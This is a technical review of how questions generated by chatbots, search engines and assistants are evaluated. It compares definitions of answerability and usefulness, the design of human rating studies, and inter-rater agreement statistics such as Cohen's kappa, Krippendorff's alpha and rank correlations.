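# Evaluating Generated Questions in Conversational Systems: Automatic Scores and Human Judgement

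## What conversational systems ask, and what makes a question answerable or useful

A conversational system is a program that people write or speak to in ordinary language, such as a chatbot, a voice assistant or a search engine that replies in sentences. Users ask most of the questions, but the systems ask some too. They ask what a vague request means, suggest questions the user might ask next, and turn documents into questions that the documents answer. People who build, buy or study these systems need to judge whether the questions are good. This is harder than checking answers against the facts, because a question is neither true nor false, and two very different questions may serve the same person equally well.

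Evaluators therefore look at other properties, especially answerability (whether someone or something can answer the question) and usefulness (whether asking the question and getting an answer brings the user closer to what they need). In the research literature, each term covers several things, and in practice a question can have some of them without the others.

### Three kinds of generated question

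A generated question is written by a system rather than a person. The system asks a clarifying question to find out what an unclear request means. Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues (2020), in *ConvAI3*, collected examples for ClariQ, a research competition on such questions. In one, a user asks what Fickle Creek Farm is. The system asks whether the user wants to know the farm's location, and the user says no, they want to know where to buy its products. The system guessed wrong, but the exchange was still useful because the system now has something definite to search for.

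*Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (Gao, Bennett and colleagues, 2022), a book-length survey, lists four kinds of unclear request that researchers found in the query logs of the search engine Bing. A word may have two meanings, such as "trec", which stands for both a conference on text retrieval and the Texas Real Estate Commission. The meaning may be clear but not the preference, as when someone searches for sneakers without saying whether they are for women or children. The topic may be too broad. Or a comparison may help, say between an Xbox and a PlayStation for someone who wants a games console. A voice assistant gains more from asking because it has no room to mix results for several interpretations, as a search engine with a full screen can. Bing has also asked clarifying questions: *MIMICS* (2020), a data collection from that search engine, describes a pane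 above the results with one question and up to five ready-made answers.

A suggested question is one the system writes for the user to ask it. *Enhancing Discoverability in Enterprise Conversational Systems with Proactive Question Suggestions* (Shen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a new employee in a marketing team who asks the assistant in an Adobe product how the platform calculates "profile richness". Below its long explanation, the assistant offers a question about the consequences of exceeding the profile richness entitlement, which the employee can click without having to work out what to type. Search engines do something similar under the heading "People also ask". *Leading Conversational Search by Suggesting Useful Questions* (Rosset, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) shows the panel for a search on the price of a Nissan GT-R, with questions about leasing the car and about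 its pros and cons. Suggestions also show users what the system can do, which they often know little about. This is the motive in *Dynamic Contexts for Generating Suggestion Questions in RAG Based Conversational Systems* (2024). In the Adobe logs, 36% of users' next questions were unrelated to what came before, which limits how well any suggestions can do.

Document-based questions are written from a text. *Adobe Summit Concierge Evaluation with Human in the Loop* (2025) describes an assistant for the Adobe Summit conference. Its builders gave passages from conference documents to a language model, which wrote short questions that the passages answer directly, and human reviewers vetted each one. Suppose a guide says that badge collection opens at seven on Monday. The model writes "When does badge collection open on Monday?" An attendee who has typed the first three words sees the question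 as a completion, accepts it, and reads "at seven". The same question can go into a test set, where an evaluator puts it to the assistant and checks for the right hour. Document-based questions therefore overlap with suggested questions, which may also come from a document.

### What an evaluation is for

When an evaluator only wants to know which of two systems asks better questions, scattered scoring mistakes do little harm as long as they affect both systems equally. *From Clicks to Preference* (2025) makes this kind of comparison for suggested questions in a chat assistant called Cici. A language model first scores each group of up to three suggestions from 0 to 3, according to how many are useful, and six human experts review the scores. The result is the difference between the new system's total and the old system's total.

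Filtering leaves less room for error, since each question is shown or discarded based on its own score. The Adobe Summit team kept a follow-up question only if the system could answer it accurately and with high confidence. Such a filter probably discards some good questions without anyone noticing, which may be acceptable if showing a bad question does more harm than leaving out a good one.

Flaws in a score matter most when it is used in training, because the model drifts towards whatever the score rewards. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, trained a small model to ask about incomplete bug reports, and part of its reward was the share of its questions that a user could answer. A question already answered in the report would get full marks on that measure while adding nothing, so they checked for redundancy before answerability. They also used different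 language models as judges in training and in the final evaluation, because a system's scores from the judge that trained it are weak evidence of its quality. *Generative Query Suggestion via Intent Coverage and Query-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) used Qwen-Max both in training and as one of the judges, so the researchers treat users' clicks and human comparisons as their main independent evidence.

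### Answerable from what, or by whom

The strictest definitions of answerability are tied to a given text. *RAGalyst* (2025), a paper on testing systems that answer questions from specialist documents, counts a question as answerable if the context contains all the information needed to answer it, without assumptions or outside knowledge. *DecomposeRL* (2026), which trains a model to verify claims by breaking them into questions, gives a longer rule to its judge, also a language model. The document must state the answer, or the answer must follow directly from stated facts. The judge must give a zero to a question that the document answers only in part, to a statement presented as a question, and in any doubtful case.

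The two rules will agree on most questions but can differ on borderline ones. If a guide gives the start and length of a talk, "When does the talk end?" counts as answerable in *DecomposeRL* because the end time can be directly inferred. The wording in *RAGalyst* does not mention inference, so a strict rater might want the guide to state the end time. Answerability rates from different papers may differ for this reason alone. The instruction to give zero when in doubt also lowers the rate, which makes sense for a training reward because a lenient judge would teach the model to write vague questions.

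A question is answerable by the user if they can be expected to know the answer. According to a prompt in *What Is a Clarification?* (2026), a system should ask back only if the user can settle the matter by stating their intent, without having to know the factual answer. If a user asks who won the cup, the system can ask which cup they mean, but not whether the winner was Brazil.

For bug reports, Vijayvargiya and colleagues turned this condition into something a program can check. They removed details from full reports and let a model ask questions about the shortened versions. A judge with access to both versions then labelled each question answerable if the full report supplies the missing information, unanswerable if the full report lacks it too, and redundant if the shortened report already contains it. A person who reports a bug can copy out the error trace or look up which version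 of Python they run. They have probably never seen the order in which internal components execute, and "What is the optimal version?" asks for an expert's opinion. Anybody can respond to "Can you provide more details?", but the question doesn't specify which details.

The full report stands in for the user's knowledge, though the researchers note that real users may know more or less than it contains. By this measure, only about 37% of GPT-5's questions were answerable. Some of the rest may well have been about things the reporter knew but never wrote down.

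Simulated users (programs, usually language models, that reply in place of a person) have the same weakness. In *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026), the simulated user has a written description of what the person wants and replies "unknown" to any question the description doesn't cover. Depending on the model asking, 60% to 70% of clarifying questions got that reply, as did 75% to 87% of questions that asked only for a place. A real person nearly always knows which city they are in, so "unknown" shows that the question asked about something outside the description, which is closer to a judgement of its usefulness than of its answerability. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) instructs its simulated user to reply "I don't know" if a question is either impossible to answer or unhelpful, so a count of those replies can't separate the two faults.

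Suggesting a question that the system cannot answer is worse than suggesting nothing, because the system itself invited the user to ask it. Shen and colleagues rated answerability as one part of "validity", and told their raters to consider it only where they could determine it. Less obviously, the system must also be able to act on the answers to its clarifying questions. Kebir, Guigue and colleagues (2026), in *RAC*, warn that a system may ask about things its document collection does not cover. If the user confirms that they want one of these things, the search finds nothing. According to *Corpus-informed Retrieval Augmented Generation of Clarifying Questions* (2024), the problem begins in the data, because the document collection does not support most of the user intents in current datasets, and models trained on them offer interpretations that the system cannot serve.

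Under a second prompt in *What Is a Clarification?*, the system should ask only if at least two plausible readings lead to different answers that it can reliably give. If it can answer just one reading, it should answer that one. This saves the user a pointless exchange, but a user who meant the other reading gets an answer to something they did not ask, perhaps without noticing.

The sense of "answerable" or "useful" that an evaluator should check depends on the kind of question, and a property that one kind needs can be a fault in another. A clarifying question is worthless if the answer is already in the user's request. A suggested question is of little use to a user who knows the answer or has just read it.

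| | Answerable from a text | Answerable by the user | Answerable by the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | A fault, if the text is the user's own request | Essential | Essential for each reply that the question invites |
| Suggested question | A fault, if the text is the answer just shown | A fault: the user learns nothing new | Essential |
| Document-based question | Essential, for the source passage | Seldom matters | Essential in autocompletion; in a test set, the thing under test |

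### What counts as useful

Rosset and colleagues, at Microsoft, defined usefulness separately from relevance because nearly all their systems suggested questions on the right topic, and users did not always prefer the more relevant ones. A person who searches for "transformer architecture" probably knows what deep learning is, so the suggestion "What is Deep Learning?" is relevant but not useful. The researchers call a suggestion useful if it leads to new information the user needs or to the next step in a task, or if it helps the user find the right question to explore a topic. For the search "best hair clippers", their example is "What clippers do barbers use?", which turns a vague shopping problem into one with a practical answer.

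They also named five ways a suggestion can fail, and raters had to pick one for each suggestion they rejected. A suggestion that is off topic or badly formed misses the intent, such as a question about DVDs for someone who wants to play Netflix films on a television. "What are some cheap airlines which fly to London?" is too specific for a person who typed "book cheap flights", because most people who type that are going elsewhere. A "prequel" asks about something the user must have already known, like "Who bought out Yahoo?" after a search for "verizon yahoo purchase". The other two failures are duplicating the query and duplicating the answer at the top of the page.

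These categories make raters give reasons, which improves on a yes-or-no judgement. They also depend on guesses about what a typical user knows and wants to do next, and some of these guesses seem doubtful. For a search on used washers and dryers, the official label for "Can I store a washer and dryer in the garage?" is that it misses the user's intent, though a buyer short of space might well wonder about it. However, the researchers supported their measure with a live experiment on Bing.

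Shen and colleagues defined usefulness more narrowly, as how likely the user would be to select at least one of the suggestions as their next question. That is close to predicting clicks, and Rosset and colleagues had warned that user feedback alone may favour click-bait. Ratings under this definition also depend heavily on whose next step the rater has in mind. One Adobe rater, from the product side, preferred the new system's suggestions for usefulness 57% of the time and the old system's 23%. An engineer using the same definition preferred the new system's 41% of the time and the old system's 50%.

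Suggested questions can fail by telling users what they already know. Clarifying questions need a different test because their purpose is to get information from the user. Wang, Craswell and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Clarifying Question Generation for Conversational Search*, adapted the categories of Rosset and colleagues for this. They dropped the category for questions that duplicate the answer, since no answer exists yet, and added one for questions that are too general. Their raters marked each question Good, Fair or Bad. In one example from the guidelines, a user interested in courses writes "Tell me information about computer programming". "Are you looking for a course in computer programming" is Good. "Do you want to know what is going on with your courses" is Fair because it is only weakly related to the user's interest in courses, and "would you like to tell me about it" is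 Bad.

The interest in courses is what search researchers call a facet, one of several directions that a request could take. Raters saw the facet next to each question, along with a human-written question that they were to assume was good. The systems in the main comparison were also given the facet. A real system does not have it, and would not need to ask if it did. Under these guidelines, a question about jobs in programming could never be rated Good when the facet is courses, even though it is a sensible question for somebody who has said only "computer programming". The rating measures how well a system phrases a question about a facet it already has, not whether it would have picked a good facet itself. A reader who sees a column labelled "usefulness" may easily miss that.

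A third definition, in *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (Rahmani, Wang and colleagues, 2024), classes a clarifying question as useful if it leads to higher user satisfaction. This is attractive because it does not require guessing what the user knows. However, the labels come from two existing datasets, and in the larger one, MIMICS, trained annotators gave the labels, so they reflect how satisfied an outsider thinks a searcher would be. Such labels can also combine several qualities. In *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020), annotators gave each clarification pane one overall usefulness label that had to cover grammar, diversity and the order of the answers, among other things.

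Users can be more satisfied with a system even as they accept more of its faulty answers. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half of them first answered two clarifying questions. Each person received three answers, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task, for instance by proposing installation in two weeks when the deadline was one week. People who had answered clarifying questions were more satisfied (5.3 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale) and felt that the assistant understood them better, but they also accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, against 39% in the other group.

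People who answered the clarifying questions had reason to be satisfied, because the system's answers followed the preferences they had just stated. They also accepted more of the correct answers. But they missed more errors, which a definition of usefulness based on satisfaction alone would not account for.

### Relevance and naturalness

Almost every rating scheme also uses the terms relevance and naturalness, and an invented conversation from the ClariQ organisers helps to distinguish them from usefulness. A user types only "Zurich zoo". The system asks whether they want to know the opening hours, and they say no. It then asks whether they want to know how many elephants the zoo has, and the user replies "You are reading my mind!" Aliannejadi and colleagues call the elephant question relevant but unnatural. They consider a question relevant if it bears on the user's information need, for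 example by helping the system to rank documents, and natural if it suits the context of the dialogue. Nothing the user typed suggested an interest in elephants, and the organisers did not want systems to treat a conversation as a puzzle to solve with yes-or-no guesses.

The question about opening hours is on topic, and anyone at an information desk might ask it, but it was almost useless to this user because a "no" leaves every other subject open. The question about elephants happened to give the user exactly what they wanted. It would presumably fail under Rosset and colleagues' scheme as too specific, because few people who search for a zoo want to know how many elephants it has. Under Wang and colleagues' guidelines, with "number of elephants" as the facet, it would be labelled Good because it reflects the facet perfectly. Two careful schemes can therefore give the same question opposite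 labels without either rater making a mistake.

The meaning of naturalness also varies between studies. Wang and colleagues use the word only for fluency, meaning whether a question is grammatical and easy to understand, regardless of topic. Their guidelines rate "do you need to be in the team" Good for naturalness but Bad for usefulness as a response to "Tell me about defender". They rate "Do you want to know television series" only Fair for naturalness but Good for usefulness, because a user who meant the television series can say so. Definitions of relevance vary too. For Rosset and colleagues it means being on topic, which is much less than ClariQ requires. Anyone who compares naturalness or relevance scores from two studies has to read both sets of instructions first.

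### Four questions to one request

The request about "defender" shows how answerability and usefulness can differ. The word could mean the ISFJ personality type, a television series, a vehicle or a video game. Suppose the user has read in a magazine that some people are "defenders" and wants to know what sort of people they are.

The system could ask, "Do you mean the personality type, the television series, the vehicle or the video game?" The user can reply at once, and the reply rules out three of the four meanings. The question is therefore answerable, and it is also useful if the system has something to offer on each meaning.

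A conversational system could ask, "Would you like to know more about defender?" The user can answer this question, but a yes doesn't help the system work out what they want.

The question "What is its four-letter code?" is useful if judged only by the effect of an answer, because the reply "ISFJ" would settle the request completely. But a person who knew the code would hardly need to ask what a defender is.

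The question "When did the word defender enter the English language?" is neither answerable nor useful. The user doesn't know the answer, and a date would not help the system decide whether "defender" means a personality type, a series, a vehicle or a game.

Not all published schemes separate these four. Wang and colleagues require that a useful question should clarify the query "if answered by the user". Read literally, that condition covers the question about the code, since the "if" leaves open whether the user can answer. Under the labels of Vijayvargiya and colleagues, the question about the code and the one about the history of the word would probably both count as unanswerable, so the labels would not distinguish them. A simulated user of the kind in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* works from a secret, complete version of the user's question. If that version contains the code, the simulated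 user supplies it and the evaluator records a success, even though this magazine reader could not have given the code.

The distinction matters in practice because the repairs differ. The question about the code asks for the right information but needs plainer words, such as "Do you mean the personality type?" The offer to say more about defender is already in plain words, but the system needs to ask something else. A single overall rating would be low for both and wouldn't show the developer which repair to make.

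### Ways of scoring

The most direct way to score these questions is to have people rate them. The group whose ratings serve as the standard is called the human panel. Panels are slow and cost money, so evaluators also use four kinds of score that don't need new ratings for each question. Overlap metrics such as BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR count the words or word sequences that a generated question shares with a reference question, which a person wrote for the same occasion. An answering test gives the question to a program, usually with the source text, and checks whether the program returns an answer and whether that answer is right. A model judge is a language model with written instructions to rate a question or compare two of them; the rule in *DecomposeRL* is one example of such instructions. Model judges and many answering tests are reference-free metrics, meaning they don't need a reference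 question. Outcome measures track what happens after a user sees the question, such as whether they click on it, whether the search results improve after they reply, and whether they finish the task. These measures need real or simulated users.

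## Collecting human ratings to measure against

Evaluators judge an automatic score by how closely it follows human ratings of the same questions. If the raters disagreed, or gave nearly every question top marks, the comparison can't show much, however good the automatic score is.

*QGEval* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) is one of the best-documented collections of human ratings for document-based questions. Its 200 passages, each with a short answer, come from two public datasets, SQuAD and HotpotQA. Most HotpotQA questions combine facts from more than one text. Each passage has 15 questions. One is the human-written reference question, and the others come from 14 model set-ups, ranging from small fine-tuned models to GPT-4. Three people rated each of the 3,000 questions on seven criteria.

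### Criteria

Fu and colleagues first checked a sample of 100 generated questions for errors and found them in 42. Nearly half of the faulty questions did not match the answer that the model was supposed to ask for, almost a third were ambiguous, and about a fifth asked for something the passage didn't contain. After discussing these errors with two education experts, the researchers chose three criteria for language (fluency, clarity and conciseness) and four for the task (relevance, consistency with the passage, answerability from the passage and answer consistency).

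A question can be answerable from the passage but have a different answer from the one it was written for. One passage mentions a company of 40 men under William Trent and a French force of 500 that Governor Duquesne sent to relieve Saint-Pierre. A model that had to write a question with the answer "40" wrote "How many men did Duquesne send to relieve Saint-Pierre?" The passage gives the answer as 500, so the question scored 3 for answerability but 1 for answer consistency. A quiz that used this question with "40" as the correct answer would mark the right response wrong.

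Other kinds of questions need other criteria. Besides validity and usefulness, Shen and colleagues had raters judge whether the suggestions were related to the conversation, differed from one another, and helped the user discover what the Adobe product can do. The raters scored groups of suggestions rather than single questions, because they could only judge differences by comparing suggestions.

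In *YIELD*, De Lima and Yang (2026) trained models to act as interviewers in settings such as oral history and journalism, where interviewers try to get information from the other person. Their raters scored whether a question moves the conversation forward (progression), steers it (control), serves the goal of the exchange (outcome relevance), pushes for deeper information (probing) and fits the expected style of the speaker (conformity). None of these five criteria covers whether the interviewee can answer.

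### The scale

On the three-point answerability scale in QGEval, a 1 means that nobody can answer the question from the passage, and a 3 means that the passage answers it definitively. A 2 means either that the passage answers the question in part or that a reader can infer the answer to some extent. If a guide gives only a talk's start time and length, one careful rater might give a 2 to a question about when the talk ends, and another might give it a 3.

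A yes-or-no label is quicker but makes each rater choose a cutoff. In *Multimodal QUD*, Wu, Rudman and colleagues (2026) collected questions that figures in scientific papers raise for readers, and had raters decide, among other things, whether the figure and its caption alone answer each question. Most disagreements came from differences in how strict the raters were.

Longer scales let raters record finer differences, provided they know what the steps mean. De Lima and Yang used five points but described only 1, 3 and 5, so raters had to work out 2 and 4 for themselves. *Which questions should I answer?* (Wu, Mangla and colleagues, 2024) describes all five steps of its scale for salience, which is how much an answer would help a reader understand the text. A question scores 3, for instance, if it doesn't matter much to the reader whether the text answers it.

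Raters can also sort questions by what is wrong with them. In *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (2025), a study of questions that expose weak points in an argument, journalists and fact-checkers labelled each question useful, unhelpful or invalid, and had to pick one of five reasons for each invalid label. The researchers found that separating unhelpful from invalid made the labelling more consistent.

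In a pairwise comparison, the rater only says which of two candidates is better. Shen and colleagues chose this format because people tend to be more reliable at relative judgements than at absolute ones. Their raters could choose either set of suggestions, call the two equally good, or say that neither met the criterion. Without that last option, raters would have to pick a winner or call a tie even when both sets were bad. A rater who ranks four questions in effect makes six pairwise choices, but has to keep all four questions in mind.

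### Who rates, and what they see

QGEval's three raters were computer science postgraduates who worked on question generation and question answering. That seems adequate for judging whether a passage answers a question, which mostly takes careful reading. For their study of scientific figures, Wu and colleagues wanted to know whether a question bears on a paper's main argument, so they recruited 17 of the papers' authors. Authors know their papers best, but they called 90% of the questions relevant, and it's hard to find a second rater who knows a paper as well. Co-authors gave second ratings for 40 of the 708 questions.

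De Lima and Yang had crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rate both the real interviewers' words and questions from a model guided only by a prompt. The workers scored the model higher on all five criteria, even conformity, where it got 4.20 and the interviewers 3.97. De Lima and Yang suspect that the workers rewarded fuller turns. In one of their samples, a man from the US space programme recalls the hard times around two astronauts and says that things worked out in the end. The real interviewer answers, "Well, things certainly did work out very well." The prompted model produces a paragraph that names both astronauts and asks how it felt to see the programme close. The interviewer's remark deserves a very low score for probing, yet a person listening to a long story might well say it. Expert and crowd panels can differ, but the fault may lie partly with criteria that score every turn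 on probing, and changing the raters would not fix that.

Raters should not know which system wrote which question, and the order of the questions should vary. Fu and colleagues hid the systems' identities but showed all 15 questions for a passage together, so that raters would rate similar questions alike. This probably makes the scores more consistent, but an average question may look better next to fourteen poor ones.

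Seeing the source text also changes ratings. Nema and Khapra (2018) found that raters who can see it tend to fill in words missing from a question. In *Do we need to answer that question?*, Decker, Amblard and Breitholtz (2026) chose how much of the conversation raters saw for each criterion, using 7,124 generated questions about real British conversations. Raters judged salience after reading only what came before the question, because someone who had read on would know which questions turned out to matter. They judged answerability, defined as whether the speakers later answer the question, with the whole conversation in view. Agreement on salience was highest for radio and lowest for television discussions, where the original audience could see the speakers but the raters could not.

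An evaluator can also have raters answer each question before rating it. In *Savaal* (2025), a study of generated quiz questions, experts picked an answer, saw the one the system had marked correct, and then gave their ratings. They got 109 of the 1,520 questions wrong and gave those questions lower scores for clarity and usability. The questions may have been unclear and caused the mistakes, or people may rate a question lower after getting it wrong.

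### How far raters agree

Most studies have two or three people rate each question. If more raters are available, it helps to divide the work so that their shares overlap. *Revisiting NLI* (2025), which concerned answers rather than questions, had five people rate 3,000 items split into five blocks. Each person rated three blocks, so every item got three ratings and every pair of raters shared at least one block, which allowed the researchers to compare any two raters directly.

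The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items to which two raters gave the same label. Suppose two people judge whether a text answers each of ten questions. Both say yes to six and no to two, and they split on the other two, one each way. They agree on 80%. But each said yes seven times, and two people who say yes that often will agree on many questions by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

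κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A is the observed agreement, and E is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random in their own usual proportions. Here E is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, so kappa is 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026), two of the researchers judged whether 80 user queries were ambiguous and disagreed on four. Their agreement was 95% and their kappa was 0.875, which implies an E of about 0.60. These raters had also designed the study, so other people given the same instructions might agree less.

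Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree, if one label dominates. Suppose the same two raters both say yes to eight of ten new questions and again split on two, one each way. They still agree on 80%, but each now says yes nine times, so E rises to 0.82 and kappa falls to −0.11. In *MARCH* (2025), nearly all raters approved of the long answers they were judging, and the researchers attributed the low kappa to the skewed labels because raw agreement was very high.

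One remedy is Gwet's coefficient, which estimates chance agreement differently. It gives 0.66 for the first ten questions and 0.76 for the second ten. *Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering* (2026) used it for this reason when three people with medical training scored the quality of 30 questions from 1 to 5. The coefficient was 0.60, although all three gave the same score to only 57% of the questions. Gwet's coefficient can also make raters look more reliable than the ratings show. In the second set of ten, the raters never agreed that a question was bad, so there is no evidence that they could recognise one. It is safest to publish the count of each label alongside any coefficient.

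Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreement instead of agreement, and it works for any number of raters, even if some of them skipped items:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The observed part is the average distance between two ratings of the same question, and the expected part is the average distance between any two ratings in the whole set. The evaluator chooses the distance measure. With a nominal distance, any two different labels are equally far apart. An interval distance squares the gap between the scores, so 1 against 3 counts four times as much as 1 against 2.

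Suppose two raters give four questions the scores 3 and 3, 3 and 3, 2 and 2, and 1 and 2. With the interval distance, the observed disagreement is 0.25, the expected disagreement is 1.11, and alpha is 0.77. Changing the last pair to 1 and 3 would lower alpha from 0.77 to 0.13 with the interval distance, but only from 0.63 to 0.59 with the nominal distance. Weighted kappa also penalizes near misses less than large disagreements, because it weights each disagreement by the gap between the scores (linear) or the square of the gap (quadratic).

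The choice of statistic can change the impression that a study gives. Decker and colleagues published several for the same ratings:

| | Salience | Answered later in the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 51% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Linear weighted kappa | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The weighted figures for salience need some care because adjacent codes on the 0-to-8 scale can mean very different things. A 7 means that the question merely paraphrases what the speaker said, while an 8 means that someone must answer it. Decker and colleagues left out 7 and several other codes when they later computed correlations.

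Agreement also depends on whether the evaluator is comparing whole systems or single texts. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), people marked errors in generated texts, and alpha for whole systems was 0.90. Averaging over many texts cancels out much of the individual disagreement. This level of agreement is enough to choose between two systems, but filtering single questions requires agreement on single questions.

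### QGEval's second round

Fu and colleagues collected their ratings in two rounds. In the second, raters checked identical questions that had received different scores, reconsidered any score two points away from the other two raters' shared score, and discussed any question whose three scores were 1, 2 and 3. Alpha rose for every criterion.

| Criterion | Alpha, round one | Alpha, round two | Mean score (1 to 3) |
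|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.226 | 0.427 | 2.967 |
| Clarity | 0.375 | 0.576 | 2.910 |
| Conciseness | 0.515 | 0.755 | 2.917 |
| Relevance | 0.233 | 0.437 | 2.991 |
| Consistency | 0.181 | 0.445 | 2.930 |
| Answerability | 0.354 | 0.661 | 2.794 |
| Answer consistency | 0.559 | 0.800 | 2.588 |

The alpha of 0.661 for answerability no longer measures independent agreement, because a rater who gave a 1 where both colleagues gave a 3 now knew they were outnumbered. If they gave in, alpha rose whether or not they had been right. The first-round alpha of 0.354 is a better guess at how well a new rater, working alone from the same instructions, would agree with any one of the three. It doesn't reflect confusion alone, though, because nearly all the ratings were 3s, which lowers alpha just as it lowers kappa.

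The second-round labels may still be better labels. People misread passages and click the wrong button, and a second look catches that. Problems arise only when someone quotes 0.661 as proof that the criterion is clear. The same goes for Wu and colleagues and their figure questions. On whether the figure alone answers a question, kappa was 0.35 when two co-authors rated 40 questions independently, and 0.90 after they had talked and one of them had adjusted their threshold. (They used a version of kappa that assumes raters guess evenly between the labels.)

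Raters can discuss their ratings without losing an independent measure of agreement if they rate the items separately first. In *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026), two raters judged a system's responses rather than questions. They worked through 36 practice items and discussed the instructions, then rated everything separately, and only afterwards settled 100 items together. The researchers computed agreement from the separate ratings. Another option is to revise the instructions and have raters label another batch. The fact-checkers who labelled critical questions reached a kappa of 0.54 in their third round of this process, with 250 questions in each round.

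Asking raters to correct a model's labels is riskier, because they may simply accept them. In *CoPlay* (2026), a study of AI companions for video games, four people reviewed a model's labels of the companions' replies. On a criterion called support, pairs of reviewers agreed on 83% to 93% of the replies that all four saw. But most of that agreement came from both reviewers keeping the model's label, which happened in 279 of 354 comparisons. In the other 75, they agreed 45% of the time, with a kappa of 0.01. Those 75 comparisons understate agreement because they include only cases where at least one reviewer changed the label, so the true level lies somewhere between 45% and the overall figures.

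Evaluators usually want one label per question. Fu and colleagues averaged the three scores. "Where did the Mongols work?" got 1.33 for answerability, which means two 1s and a 2, but an average of 2 could come from three 2s or from a 1, a 2 and a 3. Majority voting also hides disagreement. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) cites research in which it removed real differences between groups of raters on subjective tasks. Decker and colleagues averaged the two scores for whether the speakers answered a question, but analysed the two raters' salience scores separately because they thought participants in a conversation would also have judged salience differently. Keeping scores separate makes more sense for salience than for answerability from a passage, where raters often disagree because one has missed a sentence.

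### Correlation

Agreement statistics suit two raters who use the same labels. To compare human ratings with an automatic score on a different scale, evaluators use correlation, which shows how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. The three common correlation measures all range from −1 to 1.

Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line:

r = Σ(x − mean of x)(y − mean of y) / √[Σ(x − mean of x)² × Σ(y − mean of y)²]

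Suppose people rate four questions 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an automatic metric gives them 10, 20, 30 and 100. The order is the same, but the points don't lie on a straight line, so Pearson's r is 0.89. Spearman's correlation replaces the scores with their ranks and gives 1. If no scores tie, its formula is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a question's two ranks and n is the number of questions. Kendall's correlation counts the pairs of questions that the two scores put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite order, and divides by the total number of pairs. If the metric had given 10, 30, 20 and 100, Spearman's correlation would be 0.8. Kendall's would be (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67, because the two scores agree on the order of five of the six pairs.

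Many questions get the same rating on a three-point scale, so evaluators need versions of the rank correlations that allow for ties, and should name the version they used.

Two raters' scores can be highly correlated even when the raters disagree. If one gives four questions 1, 1, 2 and 2 and the other gives them 2, 2, 3 and 3, the correlation is perfect, but they never choose the same score. This may not matter if the scores are used to rank questions, but it matters for a rule such as "discard everything below 2", because the first rater would discard two questions and the second none.

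Correlation can also show whether two criteria measure different things. In QGEval, answerability has a Pearson correlation of 0.67 with consistency and 0.54 with clarity. This makes sense because a question that is ambiguous or contradicts the passage is hard to answer from it. Conciseness and relevance barely correlate, at 0.04.

### When nearly everything gets top marks

The mean answerability score in QGEval is 2.79 out of 3, so at least 79% of the ratings must have been 3s. For relevance, at least 99% must have been. Because of this ceiling effect, the ratings no longer separate good questions from bad ones. It also weakens the check at the end of the project, when two experts reviewed 100 samples and found more than 96% of the labels correct on every criterion, because rating every question 3 would have been about 99% correct on relevance.

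Fu and colleagues tested whether the ratings could be used to distinguish the systems, and concluded that the top five do not differ significantly from the bottom five, except on answer consistency. But each test compared only two systems: the best with the worst, the third best with the third worst, and the fifth best with the fifth worst. For answerability, the best system, GPT-4 with a few examples in its prompt, scored 2.92 and the worst scored 2.65, a clear difference. The third best and third worst also differed. The fifth best and fifth worst were 0.05 apart, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). With 200 questions per system, that gap is equivalent to about eleven questions scored one point lower.

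The ratings can identify a very weak system but can't rank the systems in the middle of the table. A larger sample would help a little. Harder material might help more, because the questions written from HotpotQA had more faults than those from SQuAD. The systems date from 2024 or earlier, and today's models would presumably cluster even more at the top of the scale.

The ceiling also affects any metric tested against these ratings. When almost every human score is a 3, the scores vary little, and a few odd ratings can change the correlation a lot. A low correlation might then mean that the metric is bad, or just that there were too few bad questions. Pairwise comparison doesn't remove the problem, since Shen and colleagues' raters called the two sets of suggestions equally valid in 69% of cases.

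Fu and colleagues recommend more demanding criteria, such as whether a question is novel or leads to deeper thinking. These would probably spread the scores out, but people also find such criteria harder to agree on.

### Rating usefulness means imagining a user

A rater who thinks that a passage doesn't answer a question can defend that judgement by pointing to the passage. To rate usefulness, raters have to imagine what a user wants, and two raters may imagine different users. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025) gives an example from document search, the query "is cdg airport in main paris". Two raters agreed that a perfect result would give the distance or travel time from Paris. For partly relevant documents, one accepted a mention of what the journey costs, while the other wanted at least the airport's position. Kappa, in a version for any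 number of raters, was 0.08 for this query.

In *Asking for What Was Never Requested*, Levy, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) had two people judge questions that a system puts to a document search while solving a task. The raters agreed 88% of the time (kappa 0.76) on whether a question reached a need that the task had not stated. They agreed less often on which of two questions was the better next move. Both raters reached a decision on only 56 of 100 pairs, and they agreed on 68% of those (kappa 0.24). Carelessness is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because both raters passed all 13 hidden checks.

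People differ even on whether a system should ask a question at all. In *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026), participants judged whether a model should ask a follow-up question, with the options yes, optional and no. On average, 61.9% of the people who judged an item chose its most popular answer. Three people picking at random among three options would average 63%. Chance agreement falls as more people judge each item, so the result may be somewhat better than chance, but the percentage means little without the number of raters.

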